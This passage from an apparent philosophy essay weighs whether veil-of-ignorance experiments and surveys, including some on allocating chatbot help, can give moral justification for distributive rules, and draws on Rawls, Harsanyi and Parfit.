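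Even this evidence is limited, because the participants lived in a few countries, made choices for small or hypothetical stakes and mostly divided things other than help from a chatbot. Majority support also doesn't show that the people who do worst under a rule would accept it, and Rawls's argument about the strains of commitment depends on their acceptance.

The claim that popular choices are evidence that a rule is correct is more controversial. Moore and colleagues point out that philosophers already rely on intuitions, usually their own intuitions about a few hand-picked cases. If such intuitions count, it seems better to collect many people's reactions to cases that weren't designed to favour a theory. Readers may suspect that Harsanyi chose his two pneumonia patients, and Parfit his two hells, to win an argument.

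Frohlich and Oppenheimer think philosophers have failed to agree because each reasons from a single viewpoint, and that groups reasoning impartially can do better. But they argue that a popular choice has ethical weight only if the participants were varied, their backgrounds don't explain what they chose, and the group's decision reflects its members' own preferences.

A critic can accept all three conditions and still doubt that participants were making a moral choice. Participants who don't know which income they will get may only be deciding how much risk to take with their own pay. One participant wanted the widest range of incomes so that somebody would get a good payoff, and another replied that he must be feeling lucky. Parfit's objection to the veil of ignorance applies here, since pursuing your own interests without knowing your position is not obviously the same as caring about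 other people.

Utilitarians can also reply that participants confused resources with wellbeing, as some supporters of priority rules probably do. Researchers could test this by describing benefits directly, for example as hours of pain relieved, and stating how well off each group already is.

People's answers may also depend on how detailed the question is. *Is Desert in the Details?* tested whether people are more likely to reject luck as a basis for what someone deserves when the question is abstract than when it concerns a particular person. A similar difference could arise between Weidinger and colleagues' participants, who chose a general principle, and Moore and colleagues', who chose between specific proposals. If people's answers to the two kinds of question conflict, a developer can't use a survey to decide which to follow.

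Weidinger and colleagues say that their evidence can inform the moral debate but cannot settle it. This seems right, because most respondents might share a prejudice. If they thought a minority's suffering mattered less than their own, their agreement would not make it so. Adopting the most popular rule would also ignore how much the choice affects each respondent.
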